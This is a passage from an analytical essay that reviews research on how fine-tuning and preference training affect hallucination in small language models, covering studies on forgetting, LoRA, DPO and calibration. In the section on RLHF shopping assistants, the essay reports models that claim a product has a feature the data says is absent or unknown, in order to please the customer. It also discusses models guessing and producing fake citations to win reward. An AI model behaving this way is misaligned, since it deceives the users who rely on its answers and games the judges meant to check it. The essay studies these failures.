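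However, most of the change was in refusals, which may also account for the higher supported share. If the 50% model's biographies of the 214 people whom the 100% model declined were about as long as its others and had a supported share of about 23%, leaving them out would raise its overall share from 39.5% to 51.8% with no improvement in the remaining biographies. A share of 23% is plausible for obscure people. We would have to compare the three models on the people they all wrote about to find out whether the remaining biographies improved.

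The 50% and 0% models are surprisingly similar. If errors rose in proportion to the number of unknown facts, as in Gekhman's regression, the 0% model should have done clearly worse. Five passes through the data were probably too few for the model to memorize most of the unknown claims, so the slower kind of damage had little time to develop.

Kang's blind guess may explain why the first step still made such a difference. In the 100% set, the model saw refusals but almost no confident answers that went beyond its knowledge. In the 50% set, answers that stated unknown facts as certain far outnumbered the same 302 refusals. The model could then learn little from the refusals about when to abstain, and replacing the remaining known claims with unknown ones could hardly reduce that further.

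Two other results fit this explanation. On UnknownBench, the 100% model was the best of the three at refusing the unanswerable questions and answering the others. The other two refused fewer of the questions about invented concepts, and more of their refusals were to answerable questions. And when Becker and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on the original human-written answers, its supported share on biographies was only 36.0%, although 79% of the factual claims in those answers were known. The comparison is loose because that training set was larger and had not been rewritten in the same way. But it suggests that training on answers whose facts are mostly known isn't enough, at least without clear examples of refusing.

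The proportion of unknown facts may be a poor guide for another reason. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on questions about invented people and made some facts of one type, such as universities, unknown. Accuracy fell slowly at first if known universities stayed in the training data, but quickly if the researchers removed them, even when there were few unknown ones. On this evidence too, Becker's 0% model should have done worse than the 50% model. Perhaps the effect is weaker in chat data, where the facts in different answers have less in common than universities do.

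Becker and colleagues note that they did not control the number of claims per training answer, which averaged 16.5 in the 100% set, 13.8 in the 50% set and 12.6 in the 0% set because unknown claims were scarcer than known ones. This probably didn't cause the main result, since the model trained on the longest answers wrote the shortest biographies, with about 18 checked claims each, compared with 22 for the 50% model. A larger model also rewrote the training answers and may have changed more than the facts. The experiment used one base model and one dataset.

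The number of refusal examples also matters. In a separate test, Becker and colleagues used 3,165 answers with the unknown claims removed and cut the refusal examples from 302 to 100. Refusals on the biographies fell from 252 to 66, and the supported share fell from 56.2% to 43.9%, even though the facts in the answers were the same. This makes it more credible that, in Wee and Baghdadi's result, fewer "I don't know" labels could have produced many of the extra wrong answers even if the 13B model had supplied no new facts.

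## How narrow fine-tuning damages facts the model already had

Training on unknown facts can also make a model wrong about things it used to get right. For example, a model that placed Milan in Italy before fine-tuning may place it in Greece afterward. Researchers call this forgetting, although the fact may still be in the parameters. Teaching the model to abstain is a poor remedy for this error, because the model could have given the right answer.

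Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, measured forgetting separately from guessing. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on 8,000 questions about facts it knew well and 8,000 about facts it didn't know, such as which country a place is in. They tested it on other facts it had known well before this training. After one or two passes through the data, the model had learned the question format and answered 93% of the test questions correctly. As it went on to memorize the unknown facts, its accuracy fell to 78%. When the researchers left the unknown facts out, its final accuracy was 96%.

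Accuracy fell more on less firmly stored facts, from 64% to 43% for those in Gekhman's "maybe known" category. But leaving out the unknown facts also did damage. Accuracy on "weakly known" facts dropped from around 16% to 5% or less when the model trained only on the facts it recalled most reliably, and stayed near 14% when it trained on the full mix. This fits Gekhman's earlier finding that the easiest facts alone don't make the best training set.

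### Similar names interfere with each other

Kaplan and colleagues considered three possible causes: the model had learned a habit of answering without knowledge, it had run out of capacity, or the new facts had disturbed old ones about similar things. To distinguish between these, they invented up to a million places and assigned each one a real country at random. The place names were either made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), or arbitrary codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model memorized all the new facts with both kinds of name.

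After training on a million invented places, the model lost 39 points of accuracy on real places when the invented ones had city-like names, but at most 4 when they had codes instead. Limited capacity can't easily explain this gap, because the model had to store the same number of facts in both cases.

The damage also rose gradually with the similarity between the invented names and real cities. Before fine-tuning, the researchers scored how similar the model's internal vectors for the invented names were to those for real cities, with 1 meaning that two vectors point in the same direction. They then trained the model on 10,000 places of each kind.

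| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of real names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |
| Same, with one piece replaced by code | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Same, with two pieces replaced by code | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Codes only | 0.45 | 2.1 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified model of memory, in which each place has a vector k and each country a vector u. A training step on a new place with answer a changes the score of any country y for an old place by

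$$\Delta s_y = \eta \,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar{u}\rangle \cdot \langle k_{new},\, k_{old}\rangle$$

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and ū is the average country vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the two names. If a step raises the score of Greece by 1 for Bergadena, and the overlap with Milan is 0.7, it also raises the score of Greece by 0.7 for Milan. The answer for Milan changes once Greece scores higher than Italy, so the model first loses the facts where the correct answer led by a small margin.

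Because the invented places have random countries, many of these pushes cancel out. The typical disturbance therefore grows with the square root of the number of facts, so 100 times as many facts cause about 10 times the disturbance. The disturbance also shrinks as the vectors get longer, which is a reason to expect small models to forget more. The theory predicts which conditions do more damage but not how much.

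The experiment is weaker evidence about guessing than Kaplan and colleagues suggest, because it tested only places the model knew. They argue that a learned habit of answering should have done equal damage with both kinds of name. But a model with that habit could still place Milan in Italy, and would make its extra errors on places it doesn't know. Interference is a good explanation for the lost facts, but the model may also have learned to guess.

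### Two ways to protect old facts

One remedy is to freeze some parameters, leaving them unchanged during fine-tuning. Each layer of these models has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and stores much of the model's factual knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues froze everything except the attention parts. The model could then learn the question format but hardly any new facts.

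The other remedy, self-distillation, lets the model learn new facts while limiting how far its predictions move. It has three steps:

1. Train the model on known facts for one pass, so that it learns the question format.
2. Save a copy, called the teacher, whose parameters stay fixed.
3. Continue training on known and unknown facts together, with a penalty for departing from the teacher's probabilities.

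The loss in the third step is

$$L = L_{SFT} + \lambda\, KL(p_{teacher} \,\|\, p_{model})$$

The penalty resembles the KL term in RLHF, but it applies to the tokens of the training examples instead of answers the model generates. The developer therefore doesn't need a list of the old facts. A larger λ protects the old facts better but slows the learning of new ones. The results with λ = 1 appear below with those for freezing.

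| Parameters that training changed | New facts learned | Old facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward parts only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention parts only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Penalizing the distance between the old and new parameters instead preserved only 81% of the old facts. Preserving the teacher's ranking of plausible answers seems to be what matters. Penalizing divergence from the teacher on just its 76 most probable tokens worked almost as well as doing so across the whole vocabulary, while using 76 random tokens gave no benefit.

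Forgetting was much milder with ordinary instruction data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 15,000 Alpaca examples and tested it on 229 facts it had known well. Accuracy rose from 82% to 87% after three passes, then fell to 79.5% after five, about six fewer correct answers than the base model gave. Self-distillation ended at 85% and attention-only training at 86%.

### When everything about a subject is new

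Dang and colleagues studied which mixtures of facts do the most harm. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a major and a university, and taught Qwen2.5 1.5B the facts about 2,000 of them through further pretraining. They drew the known facts for fine-tuning from half of those 2,000 people and used the other half for the test. The remaining 1,000 people stayed unknown to the model, so the researchers knew exactly which facts it had seen.

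They first fine-tuned a model on known facts of all four types, then replaced all the facts of one type with unknown ones. Accuracy on the replaced type fell by more than half on average, and from 44% to 18% for universities. The other three types lost less than 3% of their accuracy on average, presumably because their training examples were still familiar. Accuracy on real questions from Wikidata fell from 20% to between 14% and 18%, depending on the type replaced.

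Keeping some universities the model already knew in the data reduced the damage, so the riskiest dataset is one in which everything about a subject is new to the model. A company could easily create such a dataset by fine-tuning a model only on its internal records.

Damage also spread to similarly worded questions. Dang and colleagues trained the model on reasoning questions about unknown people, such as whether a person's birth year is odd. Accuracy fell by 17% on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, such as whether the year is even. It fell by only 7% on questions with the same meaning but quite different wording.

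Their explanation is that learning unknown facts makes the model attend less to the person's name and, because attention weights sum to one, more to the rest of the question. If the model then answers "Which university?" with a common university, it behaves much like Kang's blind guesser, even if it still has the right fact. This makes it hard to tell whether the model has forgotten the fact or is guessing.

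Penalizing changes in attention reduced the damage, which supports the explanation. But on the Wikidata questions, attention to the names fell even further while accuracy improved, so attention can't fully explain the damage.

They also tried training on unknown facts first and finishing with known ones, a method they call KnownPatch. When known facts made up the last 20% of the data, the model was nearly as accurate on the invented people as one trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same examples together worked less well. KnownPatch also helped with types of fact that the final examples left out. Since the test facts weren't among the final examples, the model must still have had many of the facts it seemed to have lost.

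### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Many people who adapt a model on modest hardware don't retrain all its parameters. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original matrix W₀ unchanged and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so LoRA trains only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

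*A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters. LoRA mainly changed how sentences began, while full fine-tuning changed word choice throughout. Human experts traced 87% of a sample of hallucinated phrases from the fully tuned models to training examples about similar concepts, compared with 14% for LoRA. For example, one fully tuned model was asked about the largest and shortest words in English and took part of its answer from a training example about the longest basketball tournament.

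This looks like interference, but the percentages measure where hallucinations came from, not how many there were. GPT-4 did rate the LoRA models' answers as more factual. However, Ghosh and colleagues used the same learning rate, 0.00005, for both methods. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) used a rate 20 times higher for LoRA. Ghosh's LoRA models may have kept their knowledge partly because they learned so little.

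Later results support a smaller advantage for LoRA. In Kaplan's experiment, LoRA learned as many new facts as full fine-tuning and kept 83% of the old ones, compared with 78%, so it avoided only about a third of the loss. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) also found less forgetting with LoRA when models learned invented vocabulary, but the loss on Wikipedia text still rose substantially for some models, including Phi-3.5 Mini. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) adds a penalty during training to reduce the remaining damage.

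### Medicine and law

Ghosh and colleagues also tested models on medical questions. A LoRA model trained on 1,000 general examples got better ratings from GPT-4 than a fully fine-tuned model trained on 52,000 medical examples. But the two models differed in training method, amount of data and subject, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from narrow medical training.

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, isolated the effect better. At Apple, they pretrained models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on text from 12 domains, including court opinions and medical papers. They measured forgetting as the rise in the model's loss on general pretraining text, and fitted it with

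$$\Delta L = A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{((1+Bp)N)^{\alpha}} + E$$

N is the number of parameters, D the number of fine-tuning tokens and p the share of pretraining text mixed back in. The other letters are constants fitted for each domain. With 30 million tokens of legal text and p = 0, the formula gives a rise of 0.40 for the smallest model and 0.08 for the largest. So, on a geometric average, the smallest model assigns the correct next token about a third less probability than before fine-tuning, and the largest about 8% less.

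Mixing in 1% pretraining text lowers these figures to about 0.18 and 0.07. This is a large benefit for so little data, though Bethune and colleagues' claim that 1% prevents forgetting is a little too strong for the smallest model on legal text. Loss on general text is also only indirect evidence about hallucination. A model fine-tuned only on court opinions may predict legal phrasing everywhere, which raises this loss even if the model hasn't lost any facts.

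### Telling guessing from forgetting

To distinguish forgetting from learning to guess, a study should ask questions the model could answer before fine-tuning and questions it couldn't. New errors on the first set suggest forgetting. A switch from abstentions to wrong answers on the second set suggests that the model has learned to guess.

Pletenev and colleagues come closest to this design. They used LoRA to teach new facts to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already had preference training, and tested it on 21,036 questions. The original model declined to answer 3,189 of these and consistently answered 2,732 correctly.

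| New facts taught | Questions declined | Known answers lost completely |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,189 | – |
| 1 | 758 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 409 |
| 100 | 1 | 314 |

Fine-tuning on a single new fact removed three quarters of the model's refusals, but the model lost only five answers it had known. It therefore began guessing well before it forgot much. After fine-tuning on ten facts, the model had also started to repeat itself, answering with the French town of Alençon 9,393 times in roughly 210,000 replies. The high learning rate and ten passes through the data probably made these effects worse. Still, a user who fine-tunes a small model can erase its ability to abstain with very few examples, even if its developer used preference training.

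If a model stops giving an answer it knew, it's worth checking whether it has lost the fact or just can't produce it. Worked examples in the prompt, or a little training on other familiar facts, may bring the answer back. KnownPatch restored answers about the invented people, and worked examples restored much of the older knowledge in Gong's experiment. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists a similar finding by Kotha and colleagues, that fine-tuning changes which task the model infers from a prompt without erasing its abilities.

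Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, tracked how quickly fine-tuning changes a model's output and how quickly it erodes the underlying representations. They pretrained small models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the deleted rules in their output, but they could still interpret them in the input until they had trained for orders of magnitude longer. Halving the learning rate should double the time until the output changes but quadruple the time until the representations fade. The researchers saw a similar separation in a model that learned two languages and then trained on only one. Nobody has shown that facts about people and places follow the same schedule, but the results are a good reason not to assume that every wrong answer means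 the knowledge has been erased.

### Do small models forget more?

The evidence conflicts on whether larger models forget less. Bethune's models forgot less as they got larger, though the largest had only 1.27 billion parameters. In Kaplan's experiments, training on unknown facts rather than only known ones lowered Qwen2.5 1.5B's score by about 18 points, compared with 11 or 12 for two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. This matches the theory that longer internal vectors reduce interference.

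Dang and colleagues found instead that the smallest model lost the least. After one pass through training data in which every fact of one type was unknown to the model, Qwen2.5 1.5B lost 52% of its accuracy on that type, while Qwen3 8B lost 81% and Qwen2.5 32B lost 74%. The larger models trained at half the learning rate, which should have reduced the damage. They may have learned the new facts, and the unwanted behavior that came with them, more quickly.

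An earlier study by Luo, Yang and colleagues, a different group from the one behind the artificial grammar study, also found that larger models forgot more over several rounds of fine-tuning. *CapTrack* (2026) compared small, medium and large models on many abilities and found no consistent relation between size and forgetting. The clearest exception was citation handling, which deteriorated more in small models.

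## The view that ordinary preference training rewards confident errors

Preference training could make a small model hallucinate more. It raises the probability of answers that a judge likes, and a judge who can't check the facts has to rely on length, detail and tone. If such judges prefer a confident falsehood to "I don't know", adding preference training to an SFT-only model will increase the hallucination it was meant to reduce.

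### How false claims earn reward

Human annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). Language models used as judges favor longer answers even when these contain errors, and they often accept fluent falsehoods as correct. Written grading rules can also reward confident errors. In WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, a language model rates answers from 1 to 10. Kalai and colleagues note that under its instructions, "I don't know" may score lower than a "fair" answer that contains hallucinations.

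Suppose a judge adds 1 point for each claim in a biography that looks right and subtracts 3 for each error it catches. The model could add one more claim, which has a 30% chance of being true. If the judge catches one false claim in five, it will catch this one 14% of the time (0.7 × 0.2). The claim then adds 0.86 − 3 × 0.14 = 0.44 points on average, so training favors the longer biography. Adding the claim lowers the average score only if the judge catches more than about 36% of false claims.

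Citations are an extreme case, because a fake one looks just like a real one until somebody searches for it. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) built a judge that used only surface features, such as the number and format of the citations. Naboulsi trained it on the outputs of Tülu 3, an openly documented model family based on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. On the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the judge scored the finished model's answer above the base model's in 86% of pairs, largely because the finished model cited more. The figure was 79% in pairs whose citation counts differed by at most one.

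This shows what a judge who never checks would reward, but not that the judges used in training behaved that way. Naboulsi says proving it would require changing the reward during training. Also, most of the increase in fake citations had appeared by the end of SFT, before any preference training.

### Longer answers with more errors

Sheng-Chieh Lin and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, looked for the steps in standard training that make answers less factual. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, which is well above the small range, on 3,200 human-written answers and then applied DPO. For DPO, the fine-tuned model rated its own answers by how well they followed the instructions, and no human ranked them.

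| Llama 2 70B | FActScore on biographies | Correct claims per answer | False claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with five worked examples | 53.1 | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| Standard SFT | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Standard SFT, then standard DPO | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| Factuality-aware SFT | 49.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| Factuality-aware SFT, then factuality-aware DPO | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 |

Both standard steps lowered the score, SFT by 8.4 points and DPO by only 2.4. DPO produced the kind of answers its reward favored. On general instructions, the DPO model's answers were 64% longer than the SFT model's, and GPT-4 preferred them 73% of the time. When asked about the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew, the DPO model wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the SFT model kept its answer fairly short.

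The harm from the extra length varied across the three prompt sets. On biographies, DPO added 3.5 correct claims and 8.2 false ones per answer, so 30% of the added claims were correct. On 241 factual prompts from a general benchmark, it added 6.2 correct and 5.6 false claims, and the FActScore rose from 38.6 to 41.6. On a third set, it added 6.9 correct claims and 1.0 false ones, yet the FActScore fell from 54.4 to 52.9 because the score averages over answers rather than claims. False claims increased on all three sets, but the conclusion that standard DPO makes a model less accurate rests mainly on the biography results.

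The factuality-aware version changes both steps. For prompts that call for facts, Lin and colleagues replaced the human-written SFT answers with the base model's own. For DPO, they kept the ordinary pairs and added pairs of the model's most and least accurate answers, as judged by a fact-check. The resulting model scored 5.6 points higher on biographies than one given standard training and followed instructions about equally well, winning 51% of comparisons. Changing only the SFT data gained 4.0 points and changing only the DPO pairs gained 2.6, so the SFT data mattered more, even though the study is often cited against preference training.

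### A pilot with a small model

Before this, Lin and colleagues ran a pilot with Llama 2 7B that used only biographies. They had the base model write biographies of 500 people, once from memory and once with retrieved documents. The biographies written with documents were much more accurate, with a FActScore of 55.4 against 39.1. The researchers then trained on both kinds and tested the resulting models on 183 people, without documents.

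| Training of Llama 2 7B | FActScore | Correct claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| SFT on biographies from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies from documents | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, accurate over inaccurate biographies, both from memory | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, biographies from documents over those from memory | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

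The last row is the most striking result in the paper. It can't be explained by a judge preferring less accurate answers, because the preferred biographies were more accurate than the rejected ones. But they contained facts that the model didn't have, and it had no documents at test time. It apparently learned to write with the level of detail found in document-based biographies, and guessed the details. Unknown facts in SFT data cause the same problem, but DPO made it much worse. SFT on the document-based biographies lowered the score by 3.4 points compared with the base model, and DPO toward them lowered it by 15.6.

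A developer who trains a small model to prefer a larger model's answers over its own takes a similar risk. The pilot was an extreme case, though, because every preferred answer came from one source and every rejected answer from the other, while many preference datasets mix their sources.

### Telling customers what they want to hear

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested two small models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, trained with the user's immediate satisfaction as the reward. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for statements made without regard to whether they are true. The models played a shopping assistant helping a customer who wants a product with a certain feature but can see only the price. The assistant has the product data, which show that the feature is present, show that it is absent, or don't mention it.

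| Product data for the feature | Llama 3 8B claims it is present, before RLHF | After RLHF | Reply matches the data, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 61.9% | 25.8% |

Assuming the three cases are equally common, the share of replies that match the data fell from 71% to 44%. The reward still increased, and the share of replies with the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%. Replies stating that the model lacked the information nearly disappeared.

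Liang and colleagues argue that the models still had much the same beliefs about the products but no longer reported them. To measure this, they asked the model multiple-choice questions and used the probability it gave to a statement as its belief p. They then compared p with what the assistant claimed, y, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false":

$$\text{Bullshit Index} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

Here r is the correlation between belief and claim. The index is near 0 if an assistant claims only what it believes, or if it consistently lies, since its claims then depend on its beliefs in reverse. It is near 1 if the assistant's claims are unrelated to its beliefs. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF.

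Part of that increase may come from the formula, because the correlation shrinks and the index rises when nearly all claims are the same, even if the gap in belief between "true" and "false" claims stays fixed. With a gap of 1.2 standard deviations, the index is 0.40 if half of the claims are "true" and 0.64 if 90% are. So the index can't fully separate indifference to the truth from a strong lean toward "yes", though either is bad for the customer. The table is better evidence than the index.

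This is the clearest case of RLHF making small models hallucinate more, but the setting made that result likely. The reward came before the customer could discover that the feature was missing, and saying yes was the easiest way to please the customer. Unverified claims rose by about 56% in the shop, by 9% across a broader set of 100 assistant roles and by 4% on political questions. Most preference datasets also reward things other than a customer's immediate happiness.

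### Overconfidence after preference training

Preference training often harms calibration. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after reinforcement learning. GPT-4 is a large model, but Nakkiran and colleagues also saw calibration worsen after DPO in a 7-billion-parameter model family.

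The RLHF objective helps to explain this, because its best solution multiplies each answer's SFT probability by exp(r/β), as in the derivation of DPO, and then rescales. In the earlier example of the obscure poet, the model puts the birthplace at 40% for Lviv, 30% for Kraków and 30% for Vilnius. Suppose the labelers can't check, find Kraków the most plausible and score it 1 point above the others. With β = 0.5, this multiplies Kraków's probability by e², about 7.4, before rescaling. After rescaling, the probability has risen from 30% to 76% without any new evidence about the poet.

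But an accurate judge would also make the model overconfident. If there are many such poets whom the model can't tell apart, and the right city gets a reward of 1, the model's first choice gets an average reward of 0.4 because it is right 40% of the time. The other two choices average 0.3 each. With β = 0.05, training raises the probability of the first choice from 40% to 83%, although that choice is still right only 40% of the time. The model's accuracy improves slightly, from 34% to 38%, because it picks its best guess more often.

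Worse calibration is therefore weak evidence of more hallucination. It does harm if a user, or a program that decides when to abstain, relies on the model's probabilities. Developers can repair some of the damage. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that further fine-tuning improved calibration while maintaining or improving performance.

### Why right-or-wrong grading favors guessing

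Kalai and colleagues give a more general account of why hallucination survives later training. They start with pretraining and connect writing true statements to recognizing them. Take a test set in which half of the statements are valid and half are randomly chosen errors. Use the language model as a classifier by calling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

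$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{class} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The left side is the share of errors in what the model writes, err_class is the share of test statements it classifies wrongly, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability the model gives to the statements above the cutoff with their total probability in the training text.

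For example, suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cutoff is 1/364, and every date falls just below it. The model therefore classifies every statement as an error, which is wrong for half of the test set. With δ = 0, the formula gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also about 99.7%.

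The bound based on facts that appear only once in the training text applies this result to facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* introduced the bound, and the later work extended it to prompts and abstentions. The bound equals the share of facts that appear once minus several terms, one of which lowers it noticeably unless the training set is huge. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the minimum error rate is about 8% with a million training examples and 18% with 100 million.

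The bound holds for models of every size, so it can't explain why small models do worse than large ones. A small model may also fail on facts that appear many times. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work published in *Nature*, makes a similar point about publications. Their titles usually appear in many places, yet models often invent them, perhaps because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database.

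The bound also applies only to models with a small δ. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it predicts the training text very poorly. Later training can therefore remove the bound's constraint on errors by making the model less calibrated in this sense, which is another reason not to treat every loss of calibration as harmful. Kalai's co-author Santosh Vempala said in a talk that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

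On this view, preference training does not remove confident errors because developers choose models by accuracy, which rewards guessing over abstaining. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors, yet o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy. A team that used accuracy to choose between two training methods would keep the one that encourages guessing.

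This argument concerns what developers select for and doesn't measure the effects of preference training. Kalai and colleagues themselves list RLHF and DPO among the methods that reduce hallucination, including repeating conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Naboulsi adds that they attribute hallucination to both missing knowledge and bad incentives but don't separate the two causes by experiment.

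### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt their stated penalties, which the *Nature* article calls an "open rubric". They tested whether this would encourage developers to use a simple fix for hallucination, in which the model answers a SimpleQA question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The table shows the average score per question.

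| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with the fix | Score with a stated penalty of 1 | Same, with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The fix lowered all four models' accuracy, but it raised their scores when wrong answers carried a penalty. This happened whether or not the researchers told the models about the penalty, so the penalty alone was enough to reverse the result. Telling the models about it also helped, because they adjusted how often they guessed. Without the fix, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models still scored below zero without the fix, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

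The experiment included no small models. The nearest evidence is from GPT-OSS-20B, which is slightly above the small range. According to *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), prompts that praised caution reduced its confident errors, and prompts that praised competence increased them. A weaker model may respond less sensibly to a stated penalty, because doing so requires a fair estimate of its own chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could learn to be careful when the question mentions a penalty and keep guessing otherwise.

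In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that rewards change the style of a model's answers but can't remove the cause of hallucination. They say that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, must always continue the text and has no way to detect that it lacks a fact, and that an abstention is just another learned pattern. They report preventing all false answers with an external checker that compared claims with a structured store of facts and forced the model to abstain when a claim failed.

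Ackermann and Emanuilov's experiment shows that outside checking can work, but it doesn't rule out other methods. Abstaining needs no special mechanism, because a model can generate "I don't know" like any other continuation. It is harder for the model to tell when to do so. Kang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model managed this to a useful extent, abstaining more often as questions became less familiar. Ackermann and Emanuilov are more convincing when they say that incentives can't supply missing facts, a limit that matters most for small models.

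### Blaming the reward instead of the method

A defender of preference training can accept all these results and blame the rewards. The pilot with Llama 2 7B supports this reply well. DPO with one set of pairs raised the FActScore to 41.6, above the base model's score, but DPO with another set lowered it to 23.5. The loss function and the model were the same, so the choice of pairs made an 18-point difference. The shopping assistant likewise learned what its reward encouraged, and a reward given after the customer had used the product would have encouraged different behavior.

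In theory, comparisons can also favor honesty. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) models an evaluator who tries to pick the better informed of competing systems. Under its assumptions, the well-informed system can do best by reporting truthfully. The uninformed system hallucinates, and the evaluator can't always tell. When the evaluation is somewhat noisy, the uninformed system's hallucinations shift toward moderate answers that fit what the evaluator already thinks. The result is less reassuring for small models because they are more often the uninformed system.

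One weakness of comparisons is that they rank two answers without showing whether either is good. If one biography has 20 false claims and the other has 30, DPO is meant to raise the probability of the first, even if the model should have abstained. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes DPO's training signal as local to each pair, without calibration across examples. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that DPO can exploit answer length and that wrong labels distort what it learns, which is why practitioners usually limit it to clean, high-quality data.

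Developers can avoid rewarding confident errors by checking the facts in each preference pair and including abstentions among the answers. But the original claim would then have to be that small models lack a training stage that rewards accuracy. Ordinary preference training would not provide one, because its judges reward length and confidence.

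## Does hallucination fall when a preference stage is added?

Adding a preference stage usually makes a small model abstain more often, but it adds little factual knowledge. Hallucination can therefore fall sharply on questions the model can decline, while it may stay level or rise on other tasks. The evidence comes from a few model families that researchers tested before and after the stage.

### InstructGPT and supplied texts

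In the oldest comparison, adding a preference stage appears to have increased hallucination. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, a summary of the InstructGPT results, gives hallucination rates for tasks with a supplied text: 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% after SFT and 17.2% after RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues put the last figure at 21% in their paper.

SFT's success is compatible with Goldberg's argument, which covers only questions answered from memory. The increase from SFT to RLHF is harder to interpret because RLHF didn't start from the SFT models in this comparison, which were trained on 16 passes through the example answers. Ouyang and colleagues started it from separate models trained on two passes, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. OpenAI's figures don't include these starting models, so RLHF may have added hallucinations, or it may have started from a model that already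 had more of them.

The rates also combine results from models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. A reader of Goldberg's essay, posting as tomatopuree, reported from the breakdown by size in the paper's appendix that SFT was ahead only at 175 billion, and by a small margin. If so, the result would not be evidence against RLHF for small models.

But the reader's account doesn't fit the averages well. SFT leads by 9.4 points overall, so if the three sizes count equally and SFT has no lead at the two smaller ones, it must lead by at least 28 points at 175 billion parameters. The account could be right only if most of the pooled answers came from the largest model, and then the pooled rates would be a poor guide to small models.

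On TruthfulQA, RLHF does best in OpenAI's pooled scores, with 0.413 compared with 0.206 after SFT and 0.224 for GPT-3. The ranking of SFT and RLHF therefore depends on whether the test measures faithfulness to a text or resistance to popular misconceptions. Neither test covers invented facts, the usual complaint about small models.

### OLMo 3 7B on biographies

Becker and colleagues tested directly for invented facts by having each public checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B write biographies of the same 500 people. The table adds two columns calculated from their results: the number of unsupported claims and the FActScore without refusals.

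| Checkpoint | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Supported share | FActScore, refusals count as 100% | FActScore without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 | 4,638 | about 10,470 | 30.7% | 34.7 | 33.5 |
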